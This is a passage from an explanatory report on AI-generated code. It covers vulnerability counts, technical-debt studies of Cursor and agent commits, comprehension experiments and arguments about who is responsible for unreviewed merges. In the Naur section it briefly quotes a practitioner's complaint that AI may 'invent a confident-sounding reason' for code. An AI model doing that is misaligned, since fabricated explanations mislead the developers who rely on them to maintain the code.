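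Those 20 were more than a quarter of the 74 cases the project had confirmed at the time, so a single popular program can strongly affect the trend. The rise could reflect worse code, more AI code or more people looking for flaws in well-known AI projects. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds that Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures, so the count can't be used to rank the tools either.

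### Old flaws that AI has found

AI also exposes bad code by finding flaws that have been there for years. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

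A flaw may be recorded long after it was written, so AI could raise the total by finding old flaws or by adding new ones, and it is probably doing both. Microsoft's October figure probably consists mainly of old flaws, since much of the company's software is older than any AI coding tool and it seems unlikely to have written a year's worth of new flaws in a few weeks. To separate old flaws from new ones in the worldwide total, someone would have to trace each flaw to the commit that introduced it, as the Georgia Tech team does, but most advisories don't include the fix needed for that.

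To the extent that the flaws are old, human code was less secure than earlier records showed, because those records included only the flaws someone had found. Deng and colleagues' audit used modern AI auditors to examine AI-written applications, while most older figures for human software come from weaker tools and fewer hours of searching, so comparing the two makes AI-written code look worse than it should.

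But the surge doesn't show that people write less secure code than AI does. There is far more old code than new, attackers and researchers have had longer to examine it, and nobody has published the number of flaws per line for human and AI code. A fair test would have the same auditors examine human and AI code of similar age, size and purpose.

Clubic reports that attackers have consistently exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If the total has more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws has too, to around 1,400.

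Finding a flaw makes software safer only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a fix rate of about 4%, though some reports may be recent and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it. Microsoft can pay people to fix 1,400 flaws in a month, but a volunteer who maintains a small library can't, and the shop's software may depend on code from both.

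## Technical debt in projects that adopt AI tools

Code can be correct and secure and still take up its owner's time for years because it is hard to change. Suppose the shop's developer saves two hours by copying the tax calculation into the invoice code, but each later change to the tax rules takes half an hour longer because both copies need updating. Four changes use up the two hours saved, and each change after that adds half an hour of lost time. But if the shop replaces the invoice page after the first change, copying the calculation was a good decision.

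In a 1992 report on WyCash, a large financial program, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shortcuts in code to borrowing money (*Papers, Talks and Position Statements*). A little debt speeds up development, he wrote, "so long as it is paid back promptly with a rewrite" (quoted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*). The interest is the time developers lose to code that isn't quite right. Cunningham warned that enough debt could bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill.

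*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses a more formal definition from 2016, which describes technical debt as design or coding choices that are convenient in the short term but can make future changes more expensive or impossible.

Martin Fowler finds it useful to ask whether a team took on its debt deliberately, and whether doing so was prudent or reckless (Fowler, in *Technical Debt*). A shop that copies the tax rule to finish before Christmas and makes a note to merge the copies in January has taken on debt deliberately and probably prudently. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article for practitioners, also says not all reasons for taking on debt are bad.

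Teams take on a lot of debt without noticing, though. *Tech Debt* (Hammant, 2017) describes hundreds of little loans in a body of code, many of which the developers may lack the skill, experience or tools to recognize. If an agent copies the tax rule and nobody reads the code, the shop has taken out such a loan and won't know to schedule its repayment for January.

### What the measures leave out

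Researchers measure technical debt indirectly, most often by counting static analysis warnings, many of which are false alarms. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) had the AI code editor Cursor build ten programs, ran the static analysis tool SonarQube on them and checked its 4,805 warnings by hand. They threw out 1,612, about a third. One type of false alarm was for underscores in the class names of a WordPress plugin, although WordPress's documentation recommends them.

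Complexity measures count things like the different paths through a piece of code. They are good at finding code that is hard to follow, but some code is complicated because its task is complicated. A correct tax calculation for 27 countries will score worse than an incomplete one that covers only one of them. The total for a whole project also rises as the project grows, even if each new piece is simple.

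Duplication measures detect repeated text, so they miss reworded copies, as in Mao and colleagues' study. They can also miss short exact copies. SonarQube usually requires at least ten identical statements in a row, or 100 identical symbols and words, so it would miss a four-line copy of the tax rule.

Rework, meaning how much code developers rewrite soon after it is written, is the hardest measure to interpret. A large amount may mean that the first version was poor, or that the team is repaying its technical debt promptly, as Cunningham advised. A very small amount may mean that the code is good, or that everyone is afraid to change it.

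None of these measures includes the interest on the debt, meaning the extra work developers do when they later change the code. One awkward function that developers change every week can add much more work than a messy file that nobody opens again. To measure interest directly, researchers have to time people as they change the code.

### Eight hundred projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to 806 GitHub projects after they started using Cursor. The researchers dated each project's adoption from the first appearance of a file that gives Cursor its instructions. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when Cursor introduced its agent and then made it the default. The projects were mostly small, and half had no more than three contributors.

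The researchers compared the projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. They used each project's age and its activity over several months to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor, then matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar likelihood and used the same programming language. Some projects were matched with more than one adopter.

They then used difference-in-differences, the method Chen and Stratton used to study firms. Suppose a project has 100 warnings before it adopts Cursor and 150 some months later, while similar projects without Cursor go from 100 to 115. The adopter would probably have reached about 115 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is only the gap between 115 and 150, an increase of 30%. He and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each adopter's monthly results without Cursor, then averaged the gaps between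 the predicted and actual results.

In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after about two months, but warnings stayed an average of 30% higher and complexity an average of 41.6% higher.

Most of the new warnings seem to have been minor. In a sample from the Cursor projects, the largest increases were in warnings about naming and leftovers such as unused variables. The average project gained 3.8 new security warnings a month after adoption, up from 1.8, and 9.7 new logic warnings, up from 7.6. Warnings about outdated functions became rarer. This part of the study had no matched projects for comparison, so some of these changes might have happened without Cursor.

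More code normally brings more warnings and more complexity, so He and colleagues used another model that adjusted for each project's size and how it had been developing. In that model, projects with Cursor had about as many warnings as other projects growing at the same speed, and their complexity was only 9% higher. The researchers conclude that much of the debt came from the volume of code.

This explanation is somewhat too simple, because according to the paper the first model also controlled for lines of code. The models differ in other ways too, such as whether they account for the previous month's level, so the gap between 41.6 and 9 can't all be attributed to volume. Judging by the second model, Cursor's code was somewhat more complex than its quantity alone would explain.

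The 30% increase in warnings may have been a reasonable trade if the extra code gave users features they wanted. If much of that code was needless, the projects took on more maintenance for little benefit. The number of lines doesn't show which happened.

### Why the burst of speed ended

The obvious explanation is that debt slowed the projects down, and He and colleagues found that projects added fewer lines in the month after their complexity rose. They report that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added by 64.5%, but this seems to be an error in converting the model's result, which implies a fall of about 39%. By the same calculation, the 41.6% rise in complexity after adoption would cut the lines added by about 22%.

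That is far too little to cancel a threefold increase, and He and colleagues also doubt that debt is the whole explanation. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. In line with this, projects continued to add more code than expected in months when developers were still editing Cursor's instructions, and so were presumably still using it.

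If so, the return to normal speed reflects people giving up on the Cursor of 2024 and early 2025 more than it reflects technical debt. But a project that used Cursor heavily for six weeks and then dropped it still has the debt, because it has to maintain the code Cursor wrote.

### Whether Cursor caused the debt

The comparison is convincing only if the two groups would have developed in the same way without Cursor. As far as the researchers could tell, they were developing in the same way before adoption. Warnings and complexity also rose more in projects where the people who edited Cursor's instructions had made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor were responsible.

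But matching projects on their past doesn't account for what their developers plan to build. A developer might decide in March to add a payment system, and set up Cursor because there will be a lot to write. The project's amount of code, warnings and complexity would all jump that month whichever editor the developer used. The jump might well be largest for the heaviest users of Cursor, because they would have the most to build.

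The comparison projects in He et al.'s study may also have used AI, since many developers use Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving any trace in a project. The study therefore measured the effect of adding Cursor to the usual mixture of tools. The effect compared with using no AI at all could be larger.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on the statistical method. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other versions of difference-in-differences:

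| | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |
| Duplication | +7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

The two-way method is older and can give wrong results when projects adopt a tool at different times, because it sometimes uses earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method avoids this by analyzing each month's adopters separately and then averaging the results. Its estimates show no increase in warnings or complexity.

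He and colleagues point out that this method's estimates are noisy because there were often fewer than 100 adopters in a month. But noise doesn't explain a difference this large very well, since a rough 95% interval for the effect on complexity runs from a fall of 23% to a rise of 20%, which excludes the main estimate of 42%. The estimates may also differ because this method accounts only for what the projects were like before adoption, while the others also account for changes afterward.

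The researchers prefer their main method but advise caution about the results on quality, which seems right. All three methods show that projects added more code after adopting Cursor. A lasting rise in complexity is plausible but much less certain.

### Copied code

None of the three methods showed a clear change in duplication, which is surprising because critics often say AI tools copy code instead of reusing it. The figures they usually cite come from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. By its count, copied lines rose from about 8% of changed lines in 2021 to about 12% in 2024. Over the same period, moved lines, which are often a sign that developers are reorganizing code for reuse, fell from about a quarter of changed lines to less than a tenth.

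The timing matches the spread of AI tools, but GitClear has no comparison group and can't tell which lines AI wrote. Many technology companies also cut staff during those years, which may have left the remaining developers with less time to clean up code.

The two results are compatible because GitClear counts copies among recent changes, while He and colleagues counted them across the whole project. Suppose 8% of a project's 100,000 lines are copies, and the developers add 10,000 lines, of which 12% are copies. The project's share of copies rises only to about 8.4%, a change that would be very hard to detect.

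Studies that compare AI code with human code also conflict. Mao and colleagues found about half as much duplication in files with AI code as in human-written files, but Huang and colleagues found more redundancy in agents' pull requests than in people's, according to Kashif and colleagues.

Kashif and colleagues had Cursor write ten programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and wrote none of the code themselves. They guided it through one feature at a time and tested each feature before moving on. By their count, 91% of the required features worked, but CodeScene, another static analysis tool, found 1,305 design problems. Duplication was the most common, with 383 cases.

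One program was an app for learning Chinese vocabulary, with easy, medium and hard quizzes. Cursor wrote a separate function to create the quiz at each level, instead of one that works for any level, and then three more to produce the multiple-choice answers. The six functions contain about 150 lines of repeated code and only 30 unique lines. If there is a bug in how the app picks questions, somebody will have to fix it in three places.

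Another program used a single 206-line function to find the discounts that apply to a sale. The function checked who the user was, looked up the sale, searched for discounts and prepared the answer, and 19 of its statements only logged debugging messages. It might work correctly, but a developer who wanted to change the discount rule would have to find it in the rest of the code.

CodeScene found about 7.7 problems per 1,000 lines across the ten programs. That rate is hard to judge because the researchers didn't have people build the same programs for comparison. The process was much better at getting features to work than at keeping the code tidy. The example prompts include instructions to plan, build features in order, fix problems and make the menus look modern, but none to remove repetition. A developer who read the quiz code would probably notice the three near-identical functions within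 a minute and could ask Cursor to combine them.

### How long the problems last

Technical debt does little harm if somebody fixes it quickly. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traced individual problems to see how many remained. It examined 302,579 commits that carried the signature of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About half of the commits were less than three months old when the data ended in early 2026, so the study covers much newer tools than He and colleagues' does.

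For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis on the affected files before and after the change. They counted a problem as new if it appeared only afterward, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether each new problem was still present in the latest version of the project.

Static analysis found 484,366 new problems in the study's AI commits, or 1.6 per commit. That average is misleading because 91% of the commits added none that the analysis detected. The other 27,677 commits added an average of 17.5 each.

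Code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, made up 89.3% of the problems. The most common was code that catches every kind of error in the same way. If the shop's invoice code did this, a customer might get a blank page whenever anything went wrong, and the developer would not know whether the cause was a missing order or a broken database.

Another 6% could make a program fail, and 4.7% concerned security. Most of those that could cause a failure were references to something that didn't exist. In one popular project, Devin wrote code that passed a value called "cache" without creating it, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later. An agent that ran the code before finishing would probably have found it.

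AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they added. But they added more correctness problems than they removed, and about three security problems for every two they removed.

The counting rules slightly favor AI. A new problem counted only if it was on a line the commit changed, but an old problem counted as fixed if it disappeared from the file for any reason. An agent that deletes an unwanted function also deletes its code smells and gets credit for fixing them. Since the surplus of removed smells was less than 2%, it is safer to say that AI commits added about as many smells as they removed.

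Of the 464,900 problems that the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, even though developers had had more time to fix the older ones. Developers may fix most problems soon or never, but the older commits also came from different tools and projects, so the comparison isn't enough to tell.

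Some of the other 77% may not have been repaired, because a problem also disappears if somebody deletes the file or rewrites it completely. The researchers also searched every branch of each project, including separate copies where developers try things out, so some problems may be missing from the latest version because nobody merged the code. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 14% of the reported problems were false alarms.

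The total number of surviving problems had passed 100,000 by February 2026 and was still rising. It would have risen even if AI code were improving quickly, because the number of AI commits was growing so fast.

### Debt in code that people wrote

Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI commits with human ones because, they explain, a group of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of unlabeled AI work. That is a sensible reason, but without the comparison the study can't show whether AI creates more debt than people do. The 9% of AI commits that added a problem would look good if the human rate were 15% and bad if it were 4%.

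Human code has plenty of debt. The encyclopedia article *Technical debt* recounts Meir Lehman's 1980 observation that a program people keep changing becomes more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. Liu and colleagues cite two studies of real projects from before AI tools were common. Tufano and colleagues found that developers often introduce code smells during normal work, and that the smells can stay for a long time. Digkas and colleagues found that debt builds up mainly when developers add new code.

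In Tufano and colleagues' study, about 80% of the code smells survived, compared with 22.7% of AI's problems in Liu and colleagues' study. The two studies counted different kinds of problems, so this gap doesn't show that AI's are much easier to get rid of. Tufano's team looked at a few large design problems, such as classes that try to do too much, which can take days to repair. Many of the problems in Liu and colleagues' study are things like unused variables, which a developer can delete in seconds.

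If debt has always grown mainly with new code, a tool that helps developers write more code should increase debt even if the code it generates is no worse than theirs. This is close to what He and colleagues found for warnings.

### Giving the code to another developer

Borg and colleagues came closest to measuring how much extra work the debt causes later, in a two-part experiment in late 2024. First, developers added a feature to a small recipe website written in Java, some with AI and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned each of 75 new developers one of the finished versions and timed them as they added another feature without AI. About 95% of the participants across both parts were professional developers.

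The developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who received code written without AI took 173. The times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the group with AI-assisted code. The two groups ended up with almost the same test coverage (the share of the code that tests run) and similar scores on CodeHealth, a ten-point measure of maintainability from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

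The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people for the second part but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The experiment would probably have missed a 10% increase in the time it takes to change AI-assisted code, though an increase of that size would matter a great deal to a large company.

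Only a third of the people assigned to the second part finished it. If developers were more likely to give up on confusing code, the results would be missing the worst cases, but there is little sign that this favored AI. Each version went to about three people, and 40 people finished with AI-assisted code and 35 with code written without AI, roughly as expected if both groups gave up equally often.

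The researchers assigned versions to the second developers at random, but they let the first developers choose whether to use AI. Those who used it included slightly more Java beginners, so the AI versions may have matched the others despite having less experienced authors. In a further analysis, versions written by habitual AI users had slightly better CodeHealth, and the improvement remained after the second developer's changes. The first developer's skill in Java mattered somewhat more.

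During the second part, an already complicated function became worse in 55% of the AI-assisted versions and 31% of the others. But developers who had received code written without AI more often passed around individual numbers and strings where a more structured design would have been clearer. Neither difference noticeably affected how long the work took.

The first part also showed signs of a problem with code volume. The typical AI user added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the typical person without AI. But four AI submissions contained more than 2,000 new lines, and one had 10,788, although the original program had only about 2,500. Around 90% of that largest addition consisted of comments, tests and a ready-made library for styling web pages. Its CodeHealth score was still the second highest in the first part, since each file can be easy to read even when there are far too many files.

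### Why the results differ

Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI-assisted code is harder to change, while He and colleagues found more complexity and Liu and colleagues found problems that lasted for months. Much of the difference comes from the amount of work. Everyone in Borg and colleagues' experiment had to add the same feature, with or without AI. The projects on GitHub could use the time they saved to add more features, and their measured warnings and complexity included any extra code.

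Once He and colleagues allowed for this, they found no difference in warnings, and only complexity remained higher, by 9%. That isn't far from Borg and colleagues' result. An experiment with a 17% chance of detecting small effects would probably not detect the harm from a 9% increase in complexity.

Time also matters, and Borg and colleagues say they could observe only short-term effects in their experiment. Each program changed hands once and contained only a few thousand lines. A developer who finds two copies of a tax rule in a program of that size can remember both. After a year of additions there may be five copies, in files written by people who have left, and how much work each new copy adds depends on how many there are already.

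The experiment's participants also probably took more care than the average user of Cursor. They volunteered several hours of their time for a signed book about software engineering and a chance to question its author, and their code had to pass a set of tests before anyone else received it. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to reviewed AI-assisted development than to vibe coding.

The warnings may also exaggerate the harm. In the experiment, some functions had become more complicated, yet the work didn't take noticeably longer. If that is generally true, a project could collect thousands of warnings that cause very little extra work. He and colleagues similarly question whether complexity measures designed for human code are suitable for AI code.

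The tools have changed since all three studies. The most used AI tools in the experiment were the late-2024 versions of Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the newest commits in Liu and colleagues' data date from early 2026. Better agents may well leave fewer unused variables and undefined names. But technical debt takes months to cause problems, so nobody can yet know how hard it will be to maintain code from the models released in autumn 2026.

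Borg and colleagues didn't let the second developer use AI, but in late 2026 the next person to change the shop's tax rule would probably ask an agent to do it. A good agent would find and update both copies in a few minutes, so the debt would add almost no work. If the agent found only the checkout copy, the shop would charge the right tax but print the wrong tax on the invoice, and perhaps no developer would remember the second copy.

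## Whether developers understand the code they ship

A developer who knows that a shop's software contains two copies of its tax rule can keep both up to date, even if nothing in the code mentions the second copy. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) called this kind of knowledge the "theory" of a program and considered it the main product of programming, ahead of the code and its documentation. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real world, why it is written as it is, and how best to make a change that nobody planned for.

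Suppose the shop's invoice code rounds the tax on each item to the nearest cent, instead of rounding once at the end. With a 10% tax, three postcards at €1.06 each are taxed 33 cents instead of 32. The developer chose this method because the shop's accounting software uses it and the totals have to match. The code is short and tidy, and any programmer can see what it does, but one who doesn't know about the accounting software may well mistake the extra cent for a bug and remove it.

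A comment in the code could prevent that particular mistake, but Naur argues that comments aren't enough. He assumes that people always want to change the software they use, and changing it well depends on seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thinks nobody can reduce that judgment to written rules, any more than they can for recognizing a face, so documents can't fully convey it. People acquire it by building the program or by working closely with those who did. It follows that code nobody has understood is hard to change well, however clean it looks.

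Naur's main evidence is a compiler that one group wrote and another group extended. The second group had the full code, extensive notes and the first group's advice, but several of its major proposals ignored features that the notes discussed at length, and would have ruined the design. The first group spotted this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the first group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

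This is only an anecdote, and the original developers may simply have been better programmers. People also kept changing the compiler for years without them, so losing the theory made the program worse but didn't make changes impossible.

### Inherited, explained and vibe-coded programs

Naur says that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs. He calls recovering the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible". But teams often inherit code from people who have left, and the developers in Borg and colleagues' experiment typically took two to three hours to add a feature to a stranger's small program. Barn and Clark object that a program can have several theories, and that people must be able to state them independently of the program. If so, a new team needs a theory that works, not necessarily the original one.

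Naur allows that a new team can build a theory around old code, though this takes considerable effort and the team may get it wrong. He also thought completely dead programs were rare, because somebody usually remembers something about the code. But if a vibe coder never reads a program's code, there may be nobody who understands it, even when it is new.

An agent can now explain unfamiliar code on request, and it could trace the rounding through the shop's program in seconds. But the reason for the rounding isn't in the code, so the agent might have to guess. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) quotes a practitioner who complains that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason". *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams et al., 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build software engineering agents. One said that developers pass on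 some knowledge by word of mouth, but "the model has no way to ask". To deal with this, some teams have the agent stop and consult a person.

Naur's argument doesn't rule out a machine having a theory of a program. Software now recognizes faces by learning from examples instead of following written rules. A model could learn to judge similarities between programs in the same way, but it would still need the facts about this particular shop.

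A shop owner who vibe coded the invoice page may know that invoices must match the accounts, but not that the code rounds anything. The agent can find the rounding but may lack the information to explain its purpose. Naur's argument shows that neither can safely judge a change alone. Together they might judge it quite well, provided the owner mentions the accounts or the agent asks.

### Anthropic's experiment on learning

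Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much developers learn when AI helps with the work. Their experiment, part of an Anthropic research program, involved 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full answer if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and explaining the ideas behind Trio.

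The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. Anthropic reports this gap as "17%", but it is 17 percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the published figures don't quite agree. With either figure, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time if AI made no difference.

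The biggest difference was on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, so the average probably understates how much time AI saved.

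Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
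| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on AI to find and check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly as good as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so Anthropic doesn't claim that these choices caused the difference. Developers who are curious about how a library works probably ask more questions and would score better anyway. The 86% comes from just two people.

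The loss may be larger in everyday work than in the experiment, because participants knew a quiz was coming and about a third of the AI users never asked for code. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which require less thought about what to ask. But the quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later.

### Understanding code one has just produced

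Naur was concerned with understanding a particular program, which is different from learning a library. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent running GPT-4.1 that edited their code. Others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

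The agent's users built more accurate games but knew much less about their own code. They were worse at recalling what it contained and explaining what a given piece was for, though not clearly worse at predicting how the page would behave if a line changed, which is the skill closest to maintenance.

Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, using only the chatbot. The agent's users did at least as well as the others because they started with better code. Balepur and colleagues report that among people whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent's users did worse. That comparison is probably unfair to the agent, because almost anyone could get a good first version from it, while the chatbot's users needed skill to write one. A 12-question background quiz can't fully correct for that difference in skill.

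Students who reviewed the agent's changes did somewhat better on the comprehension questions. Seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically, but the seven still scored below the chatbot users' average. Six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged only 64%, so explanations don't always produce understanding. These groups are tiny, though.

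*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller loss. The 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chatbot based on Qwen3-32B. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task.

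Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 67% in code they had never seen. Their understanding of the AI-assisted code was therefore closer to an author's than to a stranger's. Using AI saved about ten minutes of writing per task and lengthened the later search for errors by only half a minute, but participants missed about one more error for every three tasks than in their handwritten code.

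That trade-off would be worthwhile for many companies, but the programs were tiny and participants had worked on them in the same session. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in their AI-assisted code. Some expected the gap in understanding to be wider on larger tasks.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one in which Copilot helped 15 people work on an existing program without improving their understanding of it, and another, with 21 people, that found no major difference with or without AI. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

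The longer-term evidence is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to the teams for two elite competitions. People who are losing interest may practice less and use AI more, so this doesn't show that AI slowed their improvement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI, while their ability without it stays flat or declines. It adds that nobody has a way to measure skill formation at the scale on which people now use AI.

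### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, used Naur's idea to explain "cognitive debt", the loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. By week seven or eight, a student team Storey taught could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code. But when Storey questioned them further, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

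The story shows what cognitive debt looks like, but not how much AI contributes to it. Storey's post doesn't mention how much of the students' code AI wrote, and the code may also have been messy.

Technical debt is a problem in the code, while cognitive debt is a gap in people's understanding of it. If everyone at the shop knows about the copied tax rule, it is technical debt but not cognitive debt. The tidy rounding code becomes a source of cognitive debt once nobody remembers the reason for it. An agent could reduce technical debt while adding cognitive debt if it reorganized the shop's whole program overnight, removing every duplicate but leaving the developers with code they no longer recognize.

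In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) adds a separate term, "intent debt", for goals and reasons that nobody has written down. A note about the accounting software would remove that debt at the shop, but it would reduce the cognitive debt only if the developers read it.

Writers often use "comprehension debt" to mean a gap in one person's understanding, but Lyu and colleagues use it for understanding that developers knowingly put off. One of their interviewees compared a piece of AI-written code to a landmine and said, "I have no choice".

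Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their work requires, so a script that nobody will ever need to change creates little debt, even if nobody understands it. The amount of AI use is a poor measure of this debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that someone can delegate heavily and still check and understand the results, while a single obscure but critical component can create a lot of debt.

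### Better drafts and weaker reviewers

AI could improve the code developers draft but leave future reviewers less able to check it. In the invented team from earlier, 8% of AI-written changes had a flaw and reviewers caught 60% of the flaws, so 3.2 flaws shipped per 100 changes. Suppose that some years later only 6% of changes have a flaw, but the team catches just 40% of the flaws because many reviewers learned to program by delegating to AI. The team would then ship 3.6 flaws per 100 changes, even though the drafts are better. To keep the number at 3.2, the share of flawed drafts would have to fall to 5.3%.

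None of these experiments shows that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) also found that experienced developers keep control of agents' work, so they may be less at risk. If the harm is mainly to learning, it will spread as newcomers join. If newcomers replace a tenth of reviewers each year, they will make up half of the total in six to seven years.

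Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that the problem could reinforce itself, because developers who understand less of their software are less able to judge what the AI does, so they rely on it more and understand even less. This is plausible, but they say that nobody has yet investigated it properly.

### If agents take over maintenance

Developers might not need this understanding if agents maintain the code. Storey reports that some people already consider it unnecessary in many cases, since managers have always had to trust their teams. Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed give bugs in code they don't understand back to an agent, then test the repair. In a survey of 80 people who build such agents, and who might be expected to favor this approach, only 54% of those who rated it called it effective.

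More of them, 67%, favored keeping the specifications and tests and regenerating the code when necessary. Surprisingly, Naur's essay partly supports this idea. He thought it was usually better to discard a dead program's code and have a new team solve the problem afresh, and AI has made rewriting much easier. But Naur wanted the new team to develop a theory as it worked. If an agent does the rewriting, the developers may understand the new code no better than the old. And if the specification doesn't mention the rounding, the new version may not match the accounts.

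Agents also have trouble understanding code, according to *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026). They will probably improve, and some human skills will matter less as they do. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering a command's exact syntax will become less important than designing a whole system.

Better models won't automatically be able to explain why the shop rounds each item separately. An agent with access to the accounting software could compare the totals and work out the reason, in which case it might hardly matter that no developer remembers it. Without that access, the agent would have no more information than a new developer, and somebody at the shop would still need to know the reason.

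## Whether the criticisms are really about missing review

Suppose the shop's agent leaves out the check on who may open an invoice, and the developer merges the code without reading it. When strangers open customers' invoices, a critic will blame the AI and a defender will blame the developer. Ptacek takes the defender's side in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, telling developers "You've always been responsible for what you merge to main" and that language models produce bad code only "if you let them".

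The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever merges code is responsible for it.
2. A competent reviewer would catch the flaws in AI drafts.
3. The tool is still worth using once somebody has paid for that review.
4. People who skip the review choose to skip it.

If all four are true, complaints about bad AI code are really complaints about the people who merged it. Ptacek doesn't apply this argument to readers who can't read code. He answers "astute point" to their objection that they have no idea what the AI wrote.

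### Responsibility and causes

Few people dispute that whoever merges code is responsible for it, and the Linux kernel project has a similar rule for anyone who submits code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* guidelines require the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility" for the contribution. The submitter, not an AI agent, must add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" tag when AI has helped. The rule arrived with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

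Under the rule, the kernel's maintainers have a person to question about every change, and that person has a reason to read the code. But the maintainers can't tell from the rule how carefully the person read it.

Knowing who is responsible for a flaw also doesn't settle what caused it. A driver who takes a sharp bend too fast and crashes is to blame. But if 20 drivers a year crash at the same bend, straightening the road would prevent some of the crashes, so it is reasonable to complain about the road.

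Deng and colleagues' experiment on security flaws shows the same thing for AI tools. Given the same short requests, a weaker model brought back old flaws more often than a mid-range one. A developer who merged the code would be equally responsible either way, so the extra flaws must come from the model.

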